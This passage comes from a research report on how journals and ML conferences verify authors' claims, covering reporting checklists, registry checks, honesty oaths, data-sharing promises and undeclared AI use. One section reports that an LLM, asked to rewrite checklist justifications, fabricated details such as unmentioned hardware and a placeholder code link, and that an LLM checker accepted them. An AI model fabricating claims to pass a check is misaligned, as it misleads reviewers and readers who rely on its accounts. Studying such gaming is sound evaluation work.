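| Queried, all 533 manuscripts | 21.1% | 13.1% | 8.0 points |
| Queried, published manuscripts only | 20.5% | 13.0% | 7.6 points |
| Queried and adequately reported in the published paper | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6 points |

Among published papers, almost all of the effect on the reviewers lasted until the authors revised, when it shrank by about two fifths. Authors adequately reported 56% of the queried items in the reminder group and 53% in the other group, so about 45% of the reviewers' requests did not lead to an adequate report, and the journals published the papers anyway. The remaining effect was at most half an item per paper, and the original trials could not rule out an effect of that size.

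The reviewers also missed many reporting problems. Those sent the list queried only about two items in ten, while published papers in the group without reminders still failed on about a third of the CONSORT items and more than half of the SPIRIT items. At least one reviewer mentioned having checked the reporting items for only 19% of manuscripts in the reminder group. Speich and colleagues point out that reviewers are unpaid and busy, and often know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Some may also have overlooked the list, which came in a separate email because the journals' software could not include it in the normal invitation.

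### Giving the check to one person

In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) describe an earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a medical weekly in Barcelona. The trial tested two measures, suggesting reporting guidelines to the clinical reviewers and adding a statistician as an extra reviewer. On a scale of manuscript quality, the suggestion brought a gain of 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, while the statistician brought a gain of 5.5. A statistician does more than look for missing items, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of checking. But it tested both measures at the same journal on the same kind of manuscripts, and only adding a reviewer clearly improved quality.

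Blanco and colleagues came closer to isolating it in their 2020 trial. For 12 of the 24 *BMJ Open* manuscripts, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked the eight core items, using the authors' checklist to find where the manuscript dealt with each one. He then wrote a report that named every gap, asked the authors to fill it, and gave an example of an adequate description. If a manuscript said only that the trial was double-blind, for instance, he asked who had been blinded. The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews. The other 12 manuscripts received only ordinary reviews.

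After one round of revision, manuscripts in the checked group adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 in the other group. After adjustment for quality at submission, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). These averages include six manuscripts that the journal rejected, for which Blanco and colleagues had to assume a final score. Excluding them raises the difference to 1.75. Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the checked group reached the maximum score. In the other group, three of nine improved slightly, and the only one with the maximum score already had it at submission.

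This was one checker at one journal with 24 manuscripts, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence from a second trial at *Medicina Clínica*, reported by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, is also inconclusive. A senior statistician wrote an additional review for a random selection of 92 papers, asking for missing items from the relevant guideline. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of those without. But the main comparison, the average gain on a five-point scale, was 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54. Speich and colleagues cite this trial as one of two that showed a strong improvement, but Cobo, Cortés and colleagues describe the effect as smaller than they had expected and not definitively demonstrated.

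The two trials differ in ways that could explain the weaker result. Most of the Barcelona papers were observational studies, and only five were randomised trials. The journal had not asked authors to follow any guideline. The statistician sent an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper, many about things that are hard to fix after a study ends, such as sample size, which he raised for 92% of the papers. Authors acted less on these suggestions than on the ordinary reviewers' suggestions. Blanco's student asked about eight items, most of which an author can supply from memory or from the trial's files.

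In the successful checks, the checker went through every item on his list, whereas the reminded reviewers picked out a few. His requests were also more specific, which seems to have mattered to the authors. Editorial pressure was much the same in both cases, since authors received the requests while the journal could still reject the paper. The nine checked manuscripts that came back had gone from 5.0 adequate items to 7.5, which closed about four fifths of the gap. By comparison, about 55% of reviewers' queries led to an adequate report. The two figures come from different items and different ways of counting, but the contrast is large.

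The doctoral student needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which Blanco and colleagues call a clear barrier to wider use. The barrier may be lower than it sounds, because *BMJ Open* sent only 28 trial manuscripts to reviewers during the roughly five-month study. Checking all of them would have taken about 41 hours, or roughly one working week. The journal *Trials* already uses specialist reviewers of this kind, according to Speich and colleagues. These reviewers may not need to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with an online tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process, though the study did not test whether this improved the papers.

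The student could find missing items because he knew what a report should contain. He could not tell whether a sentence an author added was true, because he compared the manuscript with CONSORT, not with the trial's records. Undeclared use of an LLM is even harder to detect, since a paper without the declaration looks complete. To catch a false statement or an omission that leaves no visible gap, a checker needs some record from outside the paper.

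### Checking against the trial registry

Researchers are supposed to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient, and to state its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. If the published paper has a different primary outcome, the researchers may have picked whichever result looked best. *Discrepancy review* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2022) cites an estimate, based on more than 6,000 publications, that about a third of registered studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. It also cites a survey suggesting that only about a third of people who review clinical trials look at the registration.

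In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested giving reviewers the registration details so that they didn't have to look them up. Thirteen medical journals started with their normal procedure, then switched one at a time, in random order, to sending reviewers a data sheet for each manuscript. The sheet, which editors could also see, gave the dates of registration and first enrolment, and the primary outcome as registered when enrolment began. The journals published 173 of the 419 manuscripts. The published primary outcome matched one clearly registered in advance for 38% of the papers before the switch and 40% after it. The adjusted estimate was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 15, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement.

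Some of the problems could no longer be fixed by the time reviewers saw the papers. Jones and colleagues' counts show that 49 of the 173 published trials had registered late and seven had not registered at all. No revision could have made these 56 papers pass the test, so an editor enforcing the rule could only have rejected them. Of the other 117 papers, 67 passed. In the remaining 50, the researchers had registered in time but the paper did not match a clearly registered outcome. In many of these, the authors could still have restored the original outcome or explained the change.

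The data sheet gave reviewers and editors the evidence but left them to decide what to do with it. TARG Meta-Research Group instead assigned reviewers to compare each manuscript with its registration and send its authors an itemised list of differences to correct or disclose. These reviewers had experience with registration but no special knowledge of the subjects, and they checked 21 manuscripts at two journals, one on nicotine and tobacco and one on personality. Their first method covered 18 aspects of a study and proved too laborious, partly because the registrations were vaguer than they had expected, so they cut it to eight guiding questions. Authors had hardly ever disclosed a discrepancy unprompted, but they dealt with most of the comments once they had the list. This was a feasibility study without a comparison group, and a randomised trial would be needed to show whether the published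 papers end up closer to their registrations.

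## Signed promises: honesty oaths and data-sharing statements

Journals could spend much less time checking manuscripts if signing a statement were enough to make authors more honest. Psychologists and economists have tested this with honesty oaths, in which people promise to be honest before they get a chance to profit from lying. The results are the best evidence in favour of unchecked attestations, because some oaths reduce lying, though usually only a little.

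### A tax game with 21 oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US, recruited through Prolific. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even and earned more the faster they finished, about 49 pence on average. They then reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned £1 could therefore keep an extra 35 pence by reporting nothing. The researchers knew what each person had earned but did not penalize lying.

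A control group took no oath, and everyone else got one of the 21 oaths at random. The baseline oath was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." Most of the others added a sentence to it. The table gives the results for some of the oaths. Compliance is the average share of their earnings that participants reported.

| Oath | Compliance | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
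|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Baseline: honest information "in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Names the act: reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Adds that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Adds "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | 17.9% |
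| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| Adds a wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased compliance, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. These estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the plain averages in the table. The best oath named the exact act in question and nearly halved the lost tax. Because the best result out of 21 is probably partly due to chance, Zickfeld and colleagues corrected its estimate from 8.5 to 7.4 points.

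The baseline oath was not among the ten successful ones. It resembles the general declarations on many forms, and its gain of 2.7 points could be due to chance. Appeals to character, honour and trust also failed. The successful oaths mostly specified what people had to do or what counted as lying, which leaves less room for excuses. By that logic, a journal should ask authors to state that they did not use an LLM to draft, edit or translate any part of the text, rather than to confirm that they "complied with the AI policy".

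The evidence that specific wording matters is weaker than it appears from the table. The best oath beat the baseline oath by an estimated 5.2 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for comparing 20 oaths with the baseline. They also didn't test the same information without a promise, so a plain notice that misreporting is forbidden might have worked just as well. In that case, the oath worked only as a reminder, and the commitment had no additional effect.

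Choosing the wording by intuition is risky too. Zickfeld and colleagues asked behavioural scientists, finance workers, laypeople and three LLMs to forecast the results, and none of these groups picked the best oath.

### Ticking a box or typing the words

Half of the participants who got an oath accepted it by ticking a box, and the other half retyped it. Overall, the method made less than one point of difference. For the oath that named the act, however, compliance was 86.9% among people who ticked the box and 92.4% among those who retyped the oath. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, suggests that typing made people think more about what they were endorsing.

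This matters for journals because their forms usually use tick boxes. Among people who only ticked a box, the oath that named the act did 2.1 points better than the baseline oath, a gap that chance could easily produce between groups of about 500. Among people who retyped the oath, the gap was 7.3 points. But ticking did not always weaken a good oath. The oath saying that misreporting was forbidden reached 88.3% when ticked and 90.4% when retyped.

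*Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments in which over 5,000 people could earn more by exaggerating how many number puzzles they had solved. Pledges that people only had to read and accept were mostly ineffective. Typing out the pledge reduced cheating, and the effect lasted into a second task after a short delay.

Other experiments also point to a small average effect. Researchers often measure effects with *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual results, and conventionally call 0.2 small. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results found a *d* of 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The average in the tax game was 0.09. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers several experiments in different countries, reports 0.13, though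 the oath increased dishonesty in one of them. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a larger drop, from 56% dishonest messages to 41%, but the evidence was statistically weak.

Results outside the laboratory vary more. Peer and colleagues describe a year-long randomised trial in which the British tax authority put a declaration before its online form for value added tax. The authority reported an extra £200 million from 1.5 million businesses, or about £133 each, for a one-off cost of £8,000. However, the declaration warned of fines and prosecution, and a tax authority can audit the people who sign. A pledge on Guatemala's online tax form had no effect, possibly because taxpayers closed the pop-up window it appeared in. In another study, students who signed a pledge before an exam seem to have cheated more than those who didn't, perhaps because the pledge made them think cheating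 was common.

Only one of these tests was about AI use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes asking 50 Prolific workers to agree to complete a survey without AI. None were suspected of using it, compared with 8% of workers who had not been asked. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 50 people, the true rate after the promise could be as high as 7%.

### The retracted claim about signing first

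In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. The idea was attractive because moving a signature box costs almost nothing, and governments around the world tried to apply it. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage.

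All five authors and two other researchers later ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found that signing first made no difference (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). One of these studies repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people. They also reported a problem in the insurance data, where the two groups' average odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

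In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated. The journal retracted the paper that year, as Retraction Watch reported in *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*. Data Colada later also questioned one of the laboratory experiments in *Clusterfake*.

The retraction removes the case for moving the signature box, but it doesn't show that signing is useless. Kristal and colleagues tested where people sign, and say they have too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing. Mazar and Ariely are also co-authors of the tax-game study and of *Honesty pledges*. Both teams registered their plans in advance and made their data available, so other researchers can check the results.

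### Data available on request

Researchers make a similar promise when they write that a paper's data are available on request. Unlike most statements on a submission form, this one is easy to test because anyone can ask for the data.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) examined compliance with data-sharing statements on a large scale in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They started with the articles that the publisher BioMed Central released in January 2019. Its journals require a data availability statement, and in 42% of these statements the authors offered to provide the data on reasonable request. Others made the same offer with restrictions, such as needing the data owner's permission.

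In early 2021, researchers emailed the 1,792 authors who had offered to share their data, and sent one reminder to those who didn't answer. Of these, 254 (14%) replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied data. *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), a doctoral thesis describing the same study, reports that 77 emails bounced and 1,461 went unanswered.

The thesis also lists the reasons the other 132 authors who replied did not provide data. About 25 cited patient consent, ethics committees, privacy or ownership. Twelve had left the institution or project and could no longer access the data, and one had misplaced it. Ten pointed to a web portal for requests, which the researchers chose not to use because such procedures tend to be slow. Another 33 stopped replying after the researchers answered their questions or signed a confidentiality agreement.

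Clear signs of bad faith were rare. Eleven authors refused without giving a reason, two wanted payment, and one asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" That makes 14 of the 1,792, and some of the 11 may have had good reasons that they didn't mention. Authors who didn't reply are much harder to judge. Some may never have had usable data, and others may have changed jobs or overlooked an email from a stranger. The statements also promised data only on "reasonable" request, and the researchers requesting it did not intend to analyse it. One author declined for that reason. A scientist who needed the data for a specific project might have had more success.

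The study therefore measures how often authors kept the promise, and gives little evidence of how many were dishonest when they made it. An author who lost access to the data after changing jobs may have made the promise honestly. But if patients never consented to sharing, an unqualified offer to share was wrong from the start, even if the author hadn't thought about it. A journal could catch missing consent before publication by asking to see the consent form, and could prevent lost access by requiring authors to deposit the data in a repository.

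Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who promise data are no more likely to provide them than authors who don't. Their conclusion rests partly on an earlier study in the thesis, which requested data from 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology. Only 24 of the papers had a data-sharing statement. The requests produced data for one of these and for 23 of the other 595. Both rates are about 4%, but 24 papers are too few to rule out a real difference.

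A request for data, like the Nature journals' checklist, has more effect before publication. Gabelica describes how an editor of *Molecular Brain* asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before deciding whether to publish them. Authors withdrew 21 without sending the data, and the editor rejected 19 of the remaining 20 because the data were insufficient. These manuscripts may not be typical, and a withdrawal doesn't prove that the data never existed. But these authors could not ignore the request and still be published, whereas Gabelica and colleagues wrote to authors two years after publication.

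### From a paid game to a submission form

The tax game probably makes oaths look more effective than they would be for authors submitting to a journal. A typical player could gain about 17 pence by lying, whereas an author may believe that admitting AI use could lose them a publication. Players also had to answer only one clear question, and the right answer was a number they had just seen. Authors have to decide whether "AI use" includes a sentence corrected three months ago, and the question is one of many checkboxes.

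Some differences could make authors more honest than the players. The players were anonymous, while authors sign under their own names, have reputations to protect, and could face a retraction if someone exposed a false statement. Declaring AI use also takes one sentence, whereas preparing a dataset for a stranger can take days, so the 6.8% who shared data are probably a poor guide to how many authors would answer an AI question honestly.

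In the invented journal at the start of this report, 45 authors who had used an LLM answered "no". The best oath in the tax game reduced the number of people who under-reported by about 41%. Even if the results carried over in full, about 27 false answers would remain with that oath, and about 40 with the baseline oath. Better wording takes almost no effort and is worth trying, but an editor who relied on the answers would still be wrong about many authors.

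In the tax game, participants always took the oath before making the report it was meant to keep honest. An oath on a submission form can also come before the AI declaration, but like the PLOS ONE checklist, it comes too late to change the work. A promise meant to change the work has to come earlier, as it did when ICML's reviewers agreed not to use LLMs.

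## Machine-learning conferences: reproducibility checklists

Most machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can repeat them. An editor can't repeat an animal experiment or a clinical trial. Machine learning should therefore be one of the easiest fields in which to verify checklist answers. Its conferences, which review full papers and are the field's main place to publish, have collected tens of thousands of completed checklists, but there is little evidence on how accurate the answers are.

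NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, introduced its checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Authors had to complete the checklist with their submission in May and again with the final version in October. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for whether the paper included each item, such as a link to the code, the number of runs, or error bars, which show how much a result varies. The checklist was based partly on the one used by the Nature journals.

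### A checklist and a code policy in the same year

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS also adopted a new code policy for 2019, under which it expected, but did not require, code releases for accepted papers on new algorithms. The policy and the checklist applied to the same papers, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each. ICML provides a rough comparison, because in 2019 it had a code policy but no checklist.

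| Conference | Policy on code | Checklist | Accepted papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Trial version, final papers only | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | None | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms | Required | 74.4% |

ICML's result suggests that a conference could reach a high rate without a checklist. The remaining seven-point gap between the two conferences doesn't measure the checklist's effect, because they receive different papers and worded their policies differently.

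Code sharing was also already becoming more common before the checklists. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used an LLM to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. At NeurIPS, the share of experimental papers with code grew by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it. Across seven kinds of documentation at all five conferences, growth was faster after the checklist in 15 of the 35 cases, which gives no sign that checklists sped it up.

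This test could have missed a real effect. A one-time jump in the year a checklist was introduced would not change the yearly growth before or after it. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and ICLR had introduced only an optional statement. Some kinds of documentation also had little room to grow, such as the use of open datasets, which reached 91% of papers.

Descriptions of hardware were the exception. Their growth sped up at all five conferences, rising at NeurIPS from under one point a year to nearly 12. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence after the work is finished, as they can the husbandry details that improved in the PLOS ONE trial.

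Reviewers' responses give an early hint of how accurate the 2019 answers were. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their initial submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. The other answers may still have been true, because reviewers may have overlooked a link. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of authors' answers among their open questions, and say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

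### The current NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS now asks authors to justify each checklist answer in one or two sentences, even if the answer is "not applicable", according to the template reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Under the wording in *Lost in the Request* (2026), the justification for a "yes" should point to the relevant section of the paper. If a paper has no checklist, the conference rejects it without full review. It publishes the completed checklist with the final paper.

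Answering "no" to a checklist question is often acceptable. The guidelines reprinted in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rule out rejecting a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to its contribution. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. However, the 2024 guidelines warned that reviewers would look unfavorably on a "no" to the reproducibility question if the paper was experimental. Authors therefore had more reason to give a doubtful "yes" on reproducibility than on code.

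NeurIPS automatically penalizes papers that omit the checklist, but reviewers decide whether to compare the answers with the paper. They use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In 2026, NeurIPS itself checked the attestations for position papers, using an AI detector and version histories.

### What 10,405 responses can show

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Submissions with more "yes" answers generally had higher acceptance rates, but the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference.

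Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box to get past the form. The checklist's attention check was an item on describing the model or algorithm, to which nearly everyone should answer "yes". It could catch people who answered "no" to everything, but anyone who ticked "yes" throughout would pass.

The link between "yes" answers and acceptance doesn't show that the checklist improved any papers. Careful researchers probably do better work and document it better. Acceptance is also a poor test of whether the checklist answers are accurate, since a reviewer can like a paper without noticing that one of its 19 answers is wrong.

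Reviewers at two of the conferences also rated how reproducible each submission seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Submissions whose authors said they had linked to their code scored 0.30 points higher than those without a link, the largest gap for any checklist item, though the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rates. The reviewers could see the authors' answers, so a "yes" may have raised the rating. They also judged whether someone could reproduce the results, rather than trying to do so themselves.

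To see whether reporting had improved, Magnusson and colleagues compared the responses with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge, Smith and three other researchers had checked by hand for an earlier study. Eight of ten items were more common in the later responses. But this comparison sets authors' claims against readers' findings, so exaggeration by authors could produce an apparent improvement even if the papers hadn't changed. That exaggeration could be large. About 46% of the NLP submissions claimed to link to code, and the figure would fall to about 33% if reviewers had confirmed these claims as often as they did at NeurIPS.

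Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The NLP conference EMNLP did this in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the 3,214 checklists, which were a newer version that also covers ethics and the use of AI assistants. In 15.5% of the 1,809 checklists from the main track, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had used no datasets or other research materials but had documented them. About 45% of the justifications for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. A short justification can be adequate, so the contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. Some authors also supported a "yes" by citing a section that did not address the question.

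These authors apparently knew that their answers would become public. Publication clearly did not make everyone careful. It may have helped somewhat, but there is no comparison with unpublished checklists to test this. A submission form could block the contradictions automatically, but a person or tool would have to read the paper to find a citation to the wrong section.

### An LLM that reads the checklist

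In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to check authors' answers to the NeurIPS 2024 checklist. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and justification, then wrote comments and marked the item as having no significant concerns or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results, so they could fix problems before submitting.

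Authors volunteered 234 submissions, which were versions of 184 papers. The conference received 17,491 papers that year, so the volunteers were a tiny and probably unusually conscientious group. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later abstract by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 46 of the 65 people who completed the follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and 46 said they would revise their paper or checklist. Of those 65, 59 had expected it to be useful before they used it.

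In 52 survey responses, authors described problems with the assistant. Twenty reported inaccuracies and 14 said it was too strict. It overlooked information already in papers, and in one case it requested the experimental details of a thought experiment. These numbers are not error rates, because the survey question was about problems and did not cover each verdict separately. But every author received recommendations to improve at least eight of the 15 items, and more than half received them for 12 or more. Because the warnings were so common, they can't help an editor identify the papers with serious problems.

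In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases and at least one justification in 39. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. This shows that authors responded to the tool, but the analysis covered only changes to the checklists, so it can't show whether the papers improved. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, and six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing.

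Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could get better verdicts without changing their papers. They had a second LLM rewrite the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were fabricated, but the assistant accepted them. One described hardware that the paper never mentioned, and another gave a placeholder web address for the code. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool could help authors but may be a poor substitute for human review.

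GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer reading mistakes and notice that the hardware was missing from the paper. But the assistant could not open links, and without that access even a better model could not tell a real code repository from an invented one.

### Checking the code instead

To check a "yes" on reproducibility, a reader must judge whether the paper contains enough information, and experts can disagree about that. Released code allows more definite checks, such as whether the link works, the files are there, the program runs, and its output matches the paper. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but five of 15 that shared only data. The difference is consistent with shared code making results easier to reproduce, but the samples are small, and authors who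 share code may be more careful in general.

No published audit appears to have compared a sample of NeurIPS checklist answers with the authors' code. The closest audit took place at a much smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, and is described in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026). For every experimental table and figure, authors stated which script produced it, how long the script took, and whether others could reproduce all or part of the result. An AI agent then inspected the code and tried to run it, spending up to 30 minutes on each result. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

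The audit covered 133 results in 36 accepted papers. The code produced output for 48 of them. Most of the 85 failures did not lead to a complaint, often because a full run would have taken too long or the authors had already disclosed the limitation. The reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers, and 14 involved missing code, though nine came from a single paper. Its authors admitted that several scripts they had listed as available were missing.

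All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 cases. The teams had a strong reason to cooperate because the conference would not publish a paper with unresolved problems. But in six cases, the agent recommended closing the case after confirming that the missing code had arrived, without fully reproducing the result. The audit also counted problems that needed fixing, so it doesn't give a rate of false answers.

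In repeated audits of the ten papers, the agent asked for action on 58% of results when it had the completed checklists and 72% when it had blank ones, partly because the authors had explained some of the gaps. But in one paper, the completed checklist pointed to saved results, and all three audits that followed it stopped there and missed an error. One audit with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

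Working code doesn't prove that the reported experiment took place either. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that an author could submit a program that works and report numbers from somewhere else. The 2019 NeurIPS policy even allowed authors to submit a new version of their code instead of the version they had used. Rerunning the program can reveal a mismatch, but when results vary by chance, an author can attribute a small mismatch to that variation.

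Keita and Homan want conferences to require a provenance record instead. Their system, K-Veritas, records the code, settings, computer activity and results during a run, and an independent service signs the record so that the author can't alter it unnoticed. This would tie the published numbers to a particular run. It would not reveal runs made outside the system, so an author could still try many versions in private and record only the one with the best results.

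## Journal authors: declared AI use compared with detected AI use

Several large medical publishers now require every author to state at submission whether they used AI. In the published counts, authors declared AI use for fewer than one manuscript in ten. Estimates of actual use from detectors and word counts are several times higher. Where researchers measured both declared and detected use in the same journals, most authors whose text looked AI-generated had not declared it. The gap clearly exists, but its size is uncertain because estimates depend heavily on the detector and on where researchers look for declarations.

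### The answers to a compulsory question

BMJ Group made its question about AI use compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers the answers for 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals by November of that year. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%). Of these authors, 87% said they had used it to improve their writing. More than half named a chatbot as a tool they had used, and about an eighth named a writing assistant.

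The 13 journals of the JAMA Network have asked authors to declare AI use since August 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted 2,257 declarations among 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025 (2.7%). Their later letter in *JAMA*, summarised in *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), covers more than 105,000 manuscripts up to the end of October 2025. The overall rate was 3.3%, and it rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end. At the BMJ journals, the rate rose from 4.5% to 7.3% in six months.

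AI use was growing too, so these increases don't necessarily mean that authors became more open. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that LLMs helped write 19% of biomedical papers in 2023 and 77% in 2025, about a fourfold increase. Declarations to the JAMA Network rose about 3.5-fold over roughly the same period. The two sets of papers differ, but the figures are consistent with a fairly constant share of AI users declaring it.

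The journals largely take authors' answers on trust. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told a reporter that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest". NISO (2026), a US standards body for publishers and libraries, reports that the JAMA Network has since updated its guidance for authors, so newer answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

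Declared AI use also doesn't match detected use very well by region. At the BMJ journals, the odds of declaring AI use were 28% higher for European authors than for Asian authors, according to *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, a preprint of the same study. But Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use in 2025 at 82% for papers from China and 85% for those from South Korea, compared with 53% for Germany, 33% for France and 28% for the UK. The comparison is rough because the BMJ data are a year older and come from other journals, but if AI users everywhere were equally likely to declare it, Asian authors should have declared it more often. At the JAMA Network, by contrast, authors from countries where English isn't an official language declared AI use more often than other authors.

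### Why surveys give much higher figures

AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers reported using AI (28–76% in their preprint). The surveys count people who have used AI, while the journals count manuscripts, so the difference doesn't show how much AI use was concealed.

Suppose that 100 researchers each write ten manuscripts alone, and 60 of them use AI for one manuscript each. A survey would find that 60% of the researchers use AI, but if they all answered the journals honestly, they would declare it for only 60 of 1,000 manuscripts, or 6%. The gap was extreme among the Prolific workers described earlier. Most had used ChatGPT for a study at some point, but only 1% of their submissions involved it.

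Co-authors have the opposite effect on the figures. The BMJ submissions had almost nine authors on average, and one author answered for the whole group. If each of nine authors independently had a 6% chance of using AI on a manuscript, 43% of manuscripts would involve AI. The submitting author might not know about much of that use and could answer "no" in good faith.

Surveys also count uses that leave no mark on a manuscript, such as summarising other people's papers. More specific questions produce lower figures. In one survey of 5,229 researchers, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. But by mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley were using LLMs for help with writing.

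Surveys therefore make it likely that many authors leave AI use undeclared, but they can't show how many. Researchers need both declarations and a measure of AI use from the same journals to find that out.

### Cancer journals that ask authors and also run a detector

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on submissions to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector was Pangram, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. It flagged 23% of 11,959 abstracts and 10% of 11,875 methods sections submitted in 2024.

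False positives explain very little of this. Pangram flagged 40 (0.22%) of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT was released. If it wrongly flagged abstracts at the same rate in 2024, about 26 of the 2,749 it flagged that year would be mistakes. Missed AI text is probably a bigger source of error, since Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed most rewrites by some models.

By early 2025, Pangram was flagging 36% of 7,177 abstracts, while authors declared AI use in 9% of all submissions, according to *Nature*. These percentages don't show how many flagged authors made a declaration, but they set an upper limit. If both apply to the same submissions, there were about 2,584 flagged abstracts and 646 declarations, so at most 25% of the flagged abstracts came with a declaration and at least 1,938 did not.

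The real share is probably below 25%, because some authors declare uses that a detector can't find in an abstract, such as help with code or with a paragraph elsewhere in the paper. Price quotes *Nature* as reporting that "less than 25% of authors" disclosed their AI use, which is easy to misread as meaning that nearly a quarter of all authors did so.

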